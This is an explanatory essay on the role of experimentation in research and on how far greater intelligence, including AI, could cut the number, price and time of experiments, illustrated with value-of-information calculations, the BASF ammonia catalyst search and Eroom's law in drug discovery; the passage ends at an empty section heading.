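# The role of exploration in research and development, and whether greater intelligence reduces its cost

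## Exploration in research and what it costs

Exploration is acting to find out something not yet known. A baker explores when she tries an unfamiliar flour to see how the dough behaves, whereas baking her usual loaf only uses what she already knows. The word is a technical term in artificial intelligence, above all in reinforcement learning, which trains a system with rewards for the results of its own actions. Such a system has to try actions of unknown value occasionally, or it never learns which ones are best. Scientists and engineers mostly call the same thing experimenting. Research and development depends on it heavily, because people working at the edge of what is known cannot look up the answers.

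Experiments use up money, materials and time. The question of how much of these greater intelligence could save has become more pressing as AI systems take on parts of research. A system that could work out most answers by thinking might advance technology very fast. If it still had to wait for cell cultures and test runs, as human scientists do, its advantage would be smaller, though possibly still large.

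### How activity turns into knowledge

In research, activity yields observations, observations improve knowledge, and knowledge guides the next activity. Owen Cotton-Barratt calls this cycle the knowledge production loop in *Knowledge, Reasoning, and Superintelligence* (2025), and describes it with two terms from psychology. Crystallized intelligence is how well a system performs when it draws on stored knowledge with hardly any thought, as when a person recites the multiplication table. Fluid intelligence is how much its performance improves when it thinks the problem through. Stored knowledge helps a system think, thinking leads to new ideas and actions, and the results add to the stored knowledge.

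The clearest example in *Knowledge, Reasoning, and Superintelligence* is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that beat leading human players at the board game Go. The developers started with a database of games between human experts and trained neural networks on them to get a rough sense of good play, which is the system's crystallized intelligence. A search procedure then used the networks to look ahead for strong moves, which is its fluid intelligence. The program played against itself, observed which side won, and added the games to its database. Training on the new games improved the networks, and better networks made the search stronger. A successor, AlphaZero, used the same loop but started with only the rules and no human games.

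Go suits such a loop because its rules are exact, every game ends in a clear result, and another game takes little computing time. Cotton-Barratt judged that the language models of early 2025 were borderline at completing the loop and could not yet produce new knowledge of much use to civilization. He thought the obstacles were a lack of clear feedback and the breadth of what the models would have to search. That judgement is now dated. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) report that the best model they tried on *TasteVal*, a test of how well AI systems choose experiments in AI research, did better than their human experts. But they designed the tasks to give quick, easily checked results, so the model had the clear feedback that Cotton-Barratt thought was lacking.

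Oliver Sourbut, commenting on Cotton-Barratt's post, thought the loop was missing one element, directed exploration. Ordinary or even aimless activity produces some new observations by accident. Someone who deliberately looks for informative situations, sets up events whose outcome nobody can predict, and prepares instruments to record them gets far more insight from the same time and materials. On this view, directed exploration joins stored knowledge to thinking, and the loop still runs without it, but slowly.

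### What research output depends on

In a 2025 essay, Sourbut divides research output into three factors. Throughput is the number of experiments a researcher or laboratory runs per unit of time. Modelling efficiency is how much general knowledge the researcher draws from each observation. Exploration quality is how informative the chosen experiments are.

A laboratory looking for a stronger alloy can improve its research in three ways. Buying a second furnace and testing forty samples a week instead of twenty would double its throughput. A metallurgist who finds a rule covering a whole family of alloys in twenty results has better modelling efficiency than a colleague who learns only about those twenty samples from the same results. If she then picks next week's samples to decide between two rival explanations, she improves exploration quality. People who work on machine learning often use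 "sample efficiency" for both learning more from given data and choosing better data to collect. Sourbut's distinction between the two is useful because a system can be excellent at fitting a model to existing results and poor at deciding which results to get next.

Sourbut warns against underrating throughput. He points to Wright's law, the statistical regularity that the cost of making a product falls as the total number of units an industry has made grows. He speculates that the law holds best where organisations have already reached the limit of what they can do by choosing and interpreting experiments well, so that progress comes mainly from running more of them.

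Exploration quality in turn depends on research taste and exploratory planning. Research taste is a learned ability to judge, before the results are known, which problems and experiments in a field are worth pursuing. People acquire it mostly by doing research, and it becomes outdated as the field changes. Exploratory planning is deliberate reasoning about which experiment to run next. A chemist who feels at once that a proposed reaction is not worth running is using taste. When she works out which of four reactions would rule out the most hypotheses, she is planning, though she still needs taste to come up with four worth comparing.

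General reasoning ability contributes to research mainly through planning. Sourbut asks the reader to imagine being the best reasoner in the world, inhumanly fast and with as much general knowledge as everybody else combined. Such a person would still have to do research to discover anything new, because reasoning is one input to the choice of experiments and cannot supply their results. Sourbut concludes that "You can't skip exploration!", but that a greater intelligence, whether a single mind or a group, can explore more efficiently. Groups count because different people can supply the taste, plan the experiments and run them, as they already do in research organisations. Their skills do have to fit together. A physicist with superb taste in physics is of little use to a biology laboratory until he has learned a good deal of biology.

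This argument is conceptual and includes no numerical estimate. "More efficiently" could mean a tenth fewer experiments or a hundred times fewer, which would lead to very different futures. Sourbut also qualifies the first half of the thesis. He concedes that if a researcher had a perfect simulation of some domain, running the experiments inside it would look a bit like skipping them.

### What a single experiment is worth

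In decision theory, the value of information is how much better a decision should turn out, on average, if the decision-maker makes a given observation first. An experiment is worth running if it costs less than the value of the information it provides.

Suppose a company has the money to build one of two designs and will build one in any case. Design A has a 60% chance of working, and design B has an independent 50% chance. A design that works brings in $10 million, and one that fails brings in nothing. With no further information, the company should build A, for an expected return of 0.6 × $10 million = $6 million.

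Now an engineering firm offers a test that shows for certain whether A works. With probability 0.6 the result is good, and the company builds A and earns $10 million. With probability 0.4 the result is bad, and the company builds B instead, for an expected $5 million. The expected return with the test is

0.6 × $10 million + 0.4 × $5 million = $8 million.

The test raises the expected return from $6 million to $8 million, so the company should pay up to $2 million for it. If the firm charges $500,000, the company comes out $1.5 million ahead on average. If the firm charges $3 million, the company should build A without the test.

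The same figure can be calculated from the one case in which the test helps, where A fails and B works. The test then switches the company from a failure to a success. This case has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and 0.2 × $10 million is $2 million. An observation has value only so far as it might change what somebody does. Once the company has tested A, testing B is worth nothing, because the company will build A if A worked and B if A failed, whatever a test of B shows.

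An unreliable test is worth less, and its value falls faster than its accuracy. If the test of A is right 80% of the time, its value drops from $2 million to $1 million. At 60% accuracy the test is worth nothing, because even after a bad result A would have a 50% chance of working, the same as B, so the company would have no reason to switch.

Real research is harder than this because the researcher isn't given the 60% and 50% figures. She has to estimate them, along with the value of a success, usually without writing anything down. Research taste can be understood as a trained feel for the value of information when the quantities are too vague to calculate.

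### Number, price and time

Greater intelligence could lower the cost of exploration by reducing the number of experiments, the price of each, or the calendar time they take. The example of the company with two designs can illustrate all three.

Researchers need fewer experiments when they can predict results well enough that a test costs more than it is worth. Suppose an engineer understands design A well enough to justify putting its chance of working at 95%. The probability that the test helps is now only 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, so the test is worth $250,000, and the company should skip it if it costs $500,000. Researchers can also reach the same conclusion with fewer experiments by choosing them better and making better use of each result.

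The price per experiment falls when a surrogate, meaning a simulation, a predictive model or a cheap test, replaces an expensive experiment. Total spending may not fall, because a laboratory may sensibly run many more experiments once they are cheap. If the price of the test drops to $100,000, for example, the company with the expert engineer should buy it after all. The number of experiments a laboratory runs is therefore a poor measure of how efficiently it explores.

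Tests take time as well as money. Suppose that each month of delay costs the company $400,000. Then a five-month test of A is worth nothing, even if the engineering firm performs it for free. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, treats time as one of the main limits on what very capable AI could do. Cells and animals run at a fixed speed. Growing a culture can take days or weeks, an animal experiment months, and a study in humans years. Many experiments also have to be done in sequence, because each builds on the one before. Amodei concludes that a large project such as a cure for cancer may have a minimum duration that no further intelligence can shorten. He thinks this limit can loosen over longer periods, for instance if researchers find a way to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals. Someone would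 first have to discover how to do that new kind of experiment.

A researcher can save time by running experiments in parallel, though this may mean running more than she strictly needs. Twelve one-month experiments take a year in series and a month in parallel, and may cost the same either way. But to run them in parallel, she has to choose all twelve before seeing any results, and will probably waste several on questions that the first would have settled.

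Jaffe and Sherburn built this distinction into their measurements. Each AI system or human expert in TasteVal had a single H100, a chip widely used for AI work, and ran experiments one at a time for at most 40 hours of chip time. They report the result as a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn stress that this means half the time on the same hardware, not the same time on half the hardware. A multiplier of 2 is therefore like having a chip that runs twice as fast, rather than a second chip, which would allow more experiments per round but no more rounds of learning. The multiplier doesn't distinguish between running fewer experiments and running shorter ones, since a model can save 20 hours either way.

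### Why forecasters of AI progress care

AI development also spends heavily on exploration. An AI company's most visible expense is the final training run, the long computation that produces a model for release. Before that run, researchers test ideas at smaller scale, and many fail. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how three companies divided their research and development spending on computing power, or compute. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, they took total spending from stock-market filings and estimated the cost of the final runs from the size of the released models. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

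| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest includes some spending that is not strictly exploration, such as generating artificial training data, some of which goes straight into released models. The MiniMax figure also depends on a very uncertain estimate for one video model, and without that family of models the share is about 12%. Still, even if much of the rest did not go to experiments, finding out what works probably cost these companies more than the final runs. The sums have grown since. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026, for all purposes, at about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

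A company that follows the leaders might avoid some of this expense by copying what others have found to work, and would then spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

Forecasters want to know what happens to this expense when AI systems do the research, because it affects a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model the loop with several inputs to research, including human labour, AI capability and experiment compute (the computing power used for test runs). The strength of the loop depends heavily on whether capability can substitute for experiment compute. If researchers need the two in nearly fixed proportions, as an airline needs pilots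 and aircraft, smarter systems soon run short of chips to test their ideas on, and the loop weakens. Cunningham and colleagues list this among the possible bottlenecks and do not claim to know how severe it is.

The forecast therefore depends on which cost falls. If more capable systems need fewer experiments for the same result, a company can make more progress with the chips it has, and the feedback loop can run for some time without new data centres. Cheaper experiments have a similar effect, provided that small runs reliably predict the results of large ones. But spending more money does not always reduce calendar time. Suppose an improvement takes twenty rounds of experiments, each lasting two weeks and depending on the result of the last. The project takes forty weeks, and a company with ten times as many chips finishes no sooner unless it can use them to shorten each round or reduce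 the number of rounds.

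## How far reasoning can replace experiment

Of the three ways to cut the cost of exploration, better reasoning most directly reduces the number of experiments, because a researcher who can work out a result does not have to test for it. But there are some results that no researcher can work out, however intelligent.

### Questions that thinking cannot settle

Several theories may fit the same observations. Physicists have more than one account of quantum gravity, meaning how gravity behaves at the smallest scales, and no experiment has yet shown which is right. A theoretical physicist makes this point in Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), and adds that an AI system could produce another candidate, perhaps a better one, but it would still have to be tested against data nobody has collected. Soon afterwards, in November 2026, the physicist Venkatesa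 Chandrasekaran released an 83-page proposal that he had developed with a great deal of help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that his model reproduces a known formula for the entropy of black holes, as well as Einstein's equations at low energies, and that reactions to it were mixed. Even if the mathematics is correct, agreement with accepted theory doesn't show that this proposal is the right one, because any serious rival must also agree with accepted theory.

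AI systems already reason very well when the premises fix the answer. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026) that Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each of which would take a leading expert most of a day. Astra failed to recover a differential equation from a given curve, a problem made harder by an ambiguity in the question. One miss proves little, but failures are to be expected on this kind of problem because many equations can produce nearly the same curve.

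Some quantities have to be measured. Newton's law of gravity gives the form of the attraction between two masses but not its strength. In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist who blogs as titotal explains how hard the strength is to measure. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other so weakly that a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder, and nobody could get the number by watching apples more attentively. To detect the pull between two balls, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance that turned by a tiny fraction of a degree, and a cage to keep out draughts.

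In other cases people know the rules of a system and still have no shortcut to its outcome. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls such systems computationally irreducible, because the only way to learn their state after a million steps is to carry out the million steps. A computer can sometimes run those steps much faster than nature does, so irreducibility is a weaker argument for experiment than it may look. With living cells, biologists do not know all the rules, so they have to check any model against real cells.

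Finally, the right explanation may be one that nobody has thought of. When nineteenth-century astronomers could not account for a slow drift in Mercury's orbit, some of them proposed a hidden planet, Vulcan. Nobody proposed the right explanation, curved spacetime. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might* describes the AI researcher Tom Zahavy's argument that a language model can choose the most plausible of several known explanations, as a doctor matches symptoms to a disease, but cannot invent a cause that has not yet been described.

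Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, ran a partial test of this in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026). Its staff built five virtual worlds, each with about five laws unlike Earth's, so that an AI system had to experiment with simulated instruments instead of recalling textbooks. GPT-5.5 found all five laws of the chemistry world. In the ecology, genetics and physics worlds, neither GPT-5.5 nor Gemini 3.5 Flash found more than three of the five. The scoring was generous, because ARIA counted the best of three runs and did not penalise wrong laws. Even so, working out five laws of a made-up chemistry takes more than matching textbook cases, which counts somewhat against Zahavy. The result does not refute him, because ARIA's staff must have been able to describe the laws to program them.

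### The smallest number of tests

If a researcher runs n experiments, each with k possible outcomes, she can get at most k^n different sequences of results. If she starts with more hypotheses than that, at least two of them lead to the same sequence, and she cannot tell them apart. So she can distinguish at most k^n hypotheses with n experiments, however intelligent she is.

A chemist has eight bottles, exactly one of which is contaminated, and a test that detects the contaminant. If she tests one bottle at a time, she may need seven tests, but three are enough if she mixes drops from several bottles. Two tests can't guarantee an answer because they have only 2² = 4 possible combinations of results, while three have 2³ = 8. She tests one mixture from bottles 5, 6, 7 and 8, another from 3, 4, 7 and 8, and a third from 2, 4, 6 and 8. Each bottle then has its own pattern of results. For example,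 if the first and third mixtures test positive and the second is clean, bottle 6 is contaminated. She can also run all three tests at the same time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, describes a related limit in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message*. On average, a yes-or-no observation can rule out at most half of the remaining probability. Suppose each hypothesis determines the result of a test, and the probability of a "yes" is p. A "yes" rules out hypotheses with a combined probability of 1 − p, and a "no", which has probability 1 − p, rules out hypotheses with a combined probability of p. The expected probability ruled out is therefore 2p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half, where it equals one half. Testing a single bottle out of eight rules out only 2 × 1/8 × 7/8, or about 22%, on average. A good planner therefore looks for tests that split the remaining probability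 evenly.

Researchers usually need many more tests than the theoretical minimum. Twenty yes-or-no results could in principle separate about a million hypotheses, and a single photograph could separate far more than a single yes-or-no test because it has vastly more possible outcomes. But researchers have to devise experiments that divide the hypotheses that evenly. Often the only practical test is to try one candidate and see whether it works, and a failure rules out only that candidate.

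How much a clever choice of tests can save depends on how regular the world is. The no-free-lunch theorems for optimisation, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, show that all search methods that never repeat a test do equally well on average, if every possible way of assigning results to a finite set of tests gets equal weight. For example, if three materials can each either work or fail, there are eight possible assignments. The first material fails in four of them. The second works in two of those four, and so does the third, so the first result doesn't help in choosing which to test next.

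The theorems show that no method of choosing experiments beats blind search without some assumption about the world. They average over all possible assignments of results to experiments, almost all of which have no pattern. But real materials with similar chemistry tend to behave alike, and a reasoner who knows such regularities can do far better than chance. She will have learned most of them from earlier observations, her own or other people's.

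### How much existing data contain

The main argument on the other side is that people leave most of the information in their data unused, and *That Alien Message* is its best-known statement. The story imagines a world where the average IQ is 140. One day the stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, in a pattern that encodes a picture. After about four million bits, the flickering stops for ten years. Scientists study the picture and develop a theory that it shows objects in a five-dimensional space. A second picture supports the theory, a third forces a major change in the equations, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect. From a handful of images, they have worked out much of the physics of another universe. Humanity in the story represents a superintelligent AI, and the less intelligent inhabitants of the other universe represent us.

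The story draws on a formal ideal called Solomonoff induction, which considers every hypothesis that a computer program could express, gives more weight to simpler ones, and updates those weights with each new bit of data. No real system can do this, because it requires unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky argues that data can reveal far more than human scientists learn from it. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

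titotal considers this wrong, or at least misleading. Three frames of a falling apple are consistent with Newtonian gravity, but also with a camera on an accelerating spaceship, or with ground that exerts a constant force on everything. To prefer Newton's law, the system would have to postulate an enormous mass somewhere out of view. More frames help less and less, since frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. titotal also invites readers to study a picture of an apple and one of some grass, and later reveals that both are computer graphics, from software that includes neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

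A defender of Yudkowsky could reply that physical laws are short. General relativity might take less than a kilobyte as a program, while a photograph can hold megabytes. But a hypothesis that predicts the photograph has to describe the camera, the planet and the apple as well as the law. Those descriptions might use up most of the photograph's information, though we can't check this by running Solomonoff induction, because it is uncomputable.

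The two writers are also debating slightly different claims. titotal disputes that the system would give relativity a fairly high probability, but Yudkowsky wrote only that the system would consider relativity. If Yudkowsky is right, a superintelligence would think of possibilities long before people do, which would partly answer Zahavy. It would still need something like Cavendish's apparatus to choose between them. Even in the story, a rival theory survives ten years of analysis by brilliant people and is refuted as soon as the second picture begins to arrive.

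People disagree in much the same way about the real history of general relativity. When Einstein completed the theory in 1915, it accounted for the drift in Mercury's orbit, about 43 arcseconds per century, with nothing adjusted to fit. In 1919 Arthur Eddington, Frank Dyson and their colleagues photographed stars near the Sun during an eclipse and found that their light bent as the theory predicted. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that careful thinkers did not need the eclipse. In their view, the rule that only new observations count is a crutch for scientists prone to hindsight bias and cheating. The physicist in Science 2.0 gives a successful prediction more weight than an explanation of something already known. Yudkowsky and Soares have the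 stronger argument here, because a theory with nothing to adjust cannot have been tuned to fit Mercury's orbit. But reasoning saves only one observation in their example, and only after astronomers had spent generations measuring that orbit.

*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much an AI system can discover from existing data. A committee would choose a historical breakthrough, give the system all the knowledge that preceded it and nothing later, and see whether the system could make the discovery itself. Success would show that reaching the idea required no further experiments. The system would, however, start with the results of all earlier experiments.

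### Ways around an experiment

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even very fast thinkers would sometimes have to wait for results. They compare research to a shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback and one hour in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse shortens the trip from three hours to 1 hour 12 minutes, most of which is spent in the shop.

They also expect a good reasoner to spend less time on experiments. It might need fewer of them, because it notices that old data already answer the question or combines several questions in one complicated test and works out the separate answers. It could save calendar time with a quicker test that is just as reliable, with many quick but unreliable tests in parallel, or with new equipment that runs experiments faster. Sometimes it could avoid a test by building a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true, though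 this would hardly be sensible if there were ten thousand possibilities.

Engineers think more before a test when the test is expensive. Changing software is cheap and quick, so programmers write something that half works, run it, and fix whatever is most broken. Launching a space probe is very expensive, so engineers spend years getting the design right. They also fit as many instruments as they can and make them controllable from Earth, so that they can try new experiments without building a new spacecraft. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that people can replace a good deal of trial and error with careful thought when they have a reason to.

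The comparison shows that the number of experiments in a field is partly a choice. It is less clear how far this applies to research. Engineers can calculate a probe's path because physicists settled the relevant laws long ago, and they test components on the ground before launch, so cheap tests replace some of the expensive ones. They also launch the probe to observe something that nobody could work out from Earth.

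Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the Human Genome Project, which researchers expected to take fifteen years and $3 billion. It finished two years (about 13%) early and $300 million (10%) under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with better methods and equipment. This late acceleration is more impressive than the overall savings, though the planners may have expected some of it.

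### Results that take their own time

The technology writer Kevin Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium, he responds to people who expected the first smarter-than-human AI to design working nanotechnology within days. Kelly expects "not much" to happen the day after such a system appears. He argues that nobody can discover how cells age by reading and thinking about all the existing literature, because the necessary data do not exist and thinking cannot supply them. Physicists similarly had to build colliders to learn what subatomic particles do.

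Kelly's objection concerns calendar time as much as the number of experiments, and like Amodei he stresses the fixed pace of living cells. He points out that a computer model of a cell may run much faster than a real cell, but researchers still have to test the model against real cells at their speed.

Kelly overstates his case when he writes that physicists a thousand times smarter would know nothing new without a collider, since they might find a good deal in existing measurements. His argument is stronger for ageing, where nobody can record a long-term effect until they have waited for it to appear. Sourbut takes the milder position that reasoning makes exploration more efficient but cannot replace it, though he too thinks nobody could develop a new kind of vaccine purely from first principles.

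### The search for an ammonia catalyst

The German chemical company BASF carried out one of the most famous experimental searches. In 1908 it acquired Fritz Haber's process for making ammonia, an ingredient of fertiliser, from nitrogen and hydrogen under high pressure. The reaction needs a catalyst, a substance that speeds it up without being used up. According to *Carl Bosch Biography*, Haber's catalysts were osmium and uranium, and BASF wanted something cheaper and easier to obtain. Carl Bosch led the work, and his assistant Alwin Mittasch ran the search.

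In his Nobel lecture, Bosch (1932) said that his team redesigned Haber's test apparatus, kept 24 copies running day and night for years, and eventually did 20,000 tests. The encyclopedia article *Alwin Mittasch* puts the number at about 10,000. Both figures include work to improve catalysts as well as to find them, so the number of distinct materials was probably much smaller. If each test took one day, running 24 at a time would cut the time for 20,000 tests from about 55 years to a little over two, but the number of tests would be the same.

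The winning material was iron oxide with small amounts of other oxides, called promoters, including those of potassium, calcium and aluminium. An important clue came from a sample of Swedish iron ore that worked much better than pure iron because of its impurities. By about 1910 the team had a catalyst with aluminium and potassium oxides, and in 1913 the first plant began production. Manufacturers still use nearly the same recipe, so BASF could have skipped most of the later tests, but at the time it had to run them to learn that they would find nothing much better.

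No theory of the period could have picked this mixture. Physicists did not develop the quantum mechanics that explains chemical bonds until the 1920s, and chemists had no way to watch individual molecules react on a metal surface. BASF's *Pioneering thinker* recounts how Gerhard Ertl worked out, decades later, how the reaction proceeds on iron. Analytica-world's *New door opened to understanding the catalysis of ammonia production* describes later X-ray measurements under pressure, which showed that the surface stays metallic during the reaction and does not turn into nitrides (compounds of the metal with nitrogen). Understanding the promoters took even longer. In 2025, according to the Fritz Haber Institute's *Behind the scenes of ammonia synthesis*, researchers reported that promoters form cement-like phases inside the catalyst and that their distribution affects how active and stable it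 is.

Later theory could have narrowed the choice of metal a great deal. Chemists now know that a good metal has to bind nitrogen strongly enough to split the molecule but weakly enough to release the atoms, and among cheap metals that points to iron. The theory would have helped much less with the promoters, which made up much of the search. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Mittasch had already settled on iron and wanted the best three promoters out of 40 candidates. That makes 9,880 combinations, before considering amounts. If some theory had ruled out 30 of the candidates, only 120 combinations would have remained. If each promoter's effect added to the others', he could have tested the 40 separately and combined the best three. But if the effects depended on the combination in no regular way, as in the worlds of the no-free-lunch theorems, he would have had to try all 9,880.

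Partial knowledge can therefore make most tests unnecessary, even when it is not enough to identify the best candidate. But acquiring such knowledge also takes experiments. Ertl and his successors learned how the catalyst works through decades of further experiments, many of them on the material that BASF had found by trial. Mass testing also continues despite this understanding. On its *Pioneering thinker* page about catalysis, BASF credits its subsidiary hte with automated, parallel methods that search for catalysts up to 100 times faster than a few years earlier. That is the company's own estimate, and it measures speed rather than how many tests a search requires.

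Kelly expects AI to speed up discovery, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to wait for some experimental results, so both sides accept that research needs some experiments and that thought can save others. They disagree about how many experiments are needed. In a search like BASF's, finding the one good mixture among 20,000 would take only fifteen yes-or-no tests if each could halve the list, but could take nearly 20,000 if the mixtures were tested one at a time. Where a real field falls between those extremes depends on how regular it is and how much of that regularity researchers already understand. Neither side estimates this for any field.

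## How many experiments better prediction saves

For a few simple kinds of search, we can calculate how many experiments a better prediction saves. These calculations are mainly about the number of experiments, but running fewer usually also takes less money and time.

### Halving the range

Suppose a computer program worked last month and fails today. Its programmers made 1,024 changes in between, one of which caused the fault. A programmer who tests the versions in order, starting with the oldest, will run about 512 tests on average. If she starts with the middle version, one test shows her which half of the changes contains the faulty one. Each further test halves the range, so ten tests are enough in total, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The method works because every version before the faulty change works and every later one fails, whereas BASF's catalyst mixtures had no such order.

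Halving the range is a special case of a more general rule, which is to run the experiment with the highest expected information gain. Information theory measures a researcher's uncertainty in bits, using the formula

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that she gives to hypothesis i. For 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, H is 10 bits. The expected information gain of an experiment is her present uncertainty minus the average uncertainty she expects to have after seeing the result. For a yes-or-no test that makes no errors, it equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the probability of a "yes". Testing the middle version gives p = 1/2 and a gain of 1 bit. Testing the oldest version, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of containing the fault, gains only about 0.011 bits.

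The rule also applies to unreliable tests. If a test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, it gains only about 0.53 bits even when it splits the possibilities equally, and the programmer needs at least about 19 tests on average instead of ten. But a test with a high expected information gain can still have no value of information, because bits measure only how much she learns, not whether the result could change her decision.

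Suppose the programmer recognises this type of fault and can narrow it down to 64 consecutive changes before running any test. If she halves the range each time, she needs six tests instead of ten, so her expertise saves four. Testing the versions in order would take about 32 tests instead of 512, so her expertise would save about 480. Prediction therefore saves the most tests when each test can rule out only one candidate.

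### Searching for rare successes

People who look for new drugs or materials often have to test candidates one at a time, and few work. If one in 200 works and researchers can't tell in advance which ones will, they need 200 tests on average to find one.

Suppose she gets a predictor that multiplies the odds of success by 10 for the candidates it selects. The odds rise from 1:199 to 10:199, which is a probability of 10/209, or 4.8%, so she needs about 21 tests on average. In general, if the predictor multiplies the odds by L, the expected number of tests is 1 + 199/L.

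| Factor by which the predictor multiplies the odds | Chance that a selected candidate works | Expected tests per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no predictor) | 0.5% | 200 |
| 10 | 4.8% | 20.9 |
| 100 | 33% | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 83% | 1.2 |

The first tenfold improvement in prediction saves 179 tests, the next saves 18, and the one after that saves fewer than two. A mediocre predictor can therefore save most of the tests that a perfect one would.

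The factor L is the share of good candidates the predictor accepts, divided by the share of bad ones it accepts. A predictor that accepts 50% of the good candidates and 5% of the bad ones has a factor of 10. Because it also rejects half of the good ones, the researcher has to run it on 400 candidates for every success. She replaces 200 tests with 400 predictions and 21 tests, which saves money only if a prediction costs less than about 45% of a test. A computer model easily meets that condition, but an animal study might not. She also needs a large supply of candidates.

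Two predictors that each cut the number of experiments by a factor of 10 would together cut it by a factor of 100, but only if their errors are unrelated. If both make the same mistakes, the second adds little.

### Picking the best of many

Sometimes a researcher wants the best candidate she can get, and any improvement counts. Suppose she has predictions for n candidates and develops the one with the highest prediction. Let r be the correlation between the predictions and the true values, which is 0 if the predictions are worthless and 1 if they are perfect. If both follow a bell curve, a candidate whose prediction is s standard deviations above the average has an expected true value of only r × s standard deviations above the average. The rest of its high score is luck. So if E(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard bell curve, the expected gain from picking the top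 candidate is

r × E(n).

E(n) is 2.51 for 100 candidates and 3.24 for 1,000. With r = 0.4 and 100 candidates, the expected gain is therefore 1.00 standard deviations. Raising r to 0.5 increases the gain to 1.25, about the same as keeping r at 0.4 and having seven times as many candidates. Having ten times as many would increase it to 1.30.

We can also express the gain as a number of tests. A researcher with no predictor can expect a gain of 1.03 if she tests four candidates perfectly and keeps the best, and 1.27 if she tests six. Ranking 100 candidates with the weaker predictor therefore gains about as much as testing four, and ranking them with the stronger one about as much as testing six. A perfect predictor would gain as much as testing all 100. To match that with r = 0.4, she would have to rank about three billion candidates, because E(n) grows so slowly.

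### Why drug research became more expensive

Scannell and Bosley's *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016) applies similar reasoning to drug discovery. Drug companies start with cheap tests on large numbers of molecules, such as whether a molecule binds to a certain protein. They then test the best few in animals, and the best of those in people. Each test result serves as a prediction of how well the molecule will work in patients. Scannell and Bosley call the correlation between the prediction and the actual outcome the test's predictive validity. They assume that predictions and outcomes both follow bell curves, count a molecule as good if its true value is above some threshold, and calculate what share of the selected molecules are good.

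Over much of the range they examined, raising predictive validity by 0.1 increases the share of selected molecules that are good more than screening ten times as many molecules does. Suppose one molecule in 100 is good and the company selects the top one in every 10,000. If the screen has a predictive validity of 0.4, their formulas imply that about 21% of the selected molecules are good. Selecting the top one in 100,000 increases this to 28%, while raising predictive validity to 0.5 instead increases it to 35%. To reach 35% with the weaker screen, the company would have to test about 800,000 molecules for each one it selects. But a company that tests only 100 molecules for each one it selects would gain slightly more from ten times as much screening. And if predictive validity is close to zero, screening more molecules achieves almost nothing.

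Adding more screens doesn't easily make up for poor ones. In another of Scannell and Bosley's calculations, one molecule in ten is good and each screen accepts the top tenth. A single screen with a predictive validity of 0.9 finds one good molecule for every 14 tested. Finding one takes 33 molecules with two screens at 0.7 and 70 with three at 0.6, and the molecules that pass are still less likely to be good than those that pass the single screen. An extra screen can even make the selection worse if it largely repeats an earlier one and is a poor predictor of success in patients.

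Scannell and Bosley wanted to explain a long decline in the productivity of drug research. From 1950 to 2010, the number of new drugs the US Food and Drug Administration approved per inflation-adjusted billion dollars of research spending halved about every nine years. This trend is called Eroom's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards, because Moore's law describes the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The cost per new drug rose nearly a hundredfold over the sixty years, even though research tools improved greatly. During the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules one chemist could make in a year rose by a factor of perhaps 800, and the cost of screening has fallen about tenfold since the mid-1990s.

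Scannell and Bosley hypothesize that declining predictive validity cancelled these gains. If researchers have a good laboratory model of a disease, they soon find good treatments and then have little reason to keep using the model. They move on to diseases that have only poor models. Scannell and Bosley also suspect that companies came to rely too much on fast molecular tests, partly because managers can count tests much more easily than they can measure predictive validity. In the most productive decades, researchers tested few compounds but often observed the effects directly in patients.

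In the model, a small decline in predictive validity could cancel a very large gain in screening. This makes the explanation plausible but doesn't establish that the decline happened. To measure predictive validity properly, researchers would have to give patients many candidates that had failed the earlier tests. Rival explanations are that companies found the easy drugs first and that each new drug has to compete with all the good older ones. Scannell and Bosley object that the first is circular if the only evidence of difficulty is the cost of research. Approvals picked up from about 2012, which they attribute to better models of certain cancers and rare genetic diseases. This interpretation fits their hypothesis, but they did not test it.

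### How noise limits the saving

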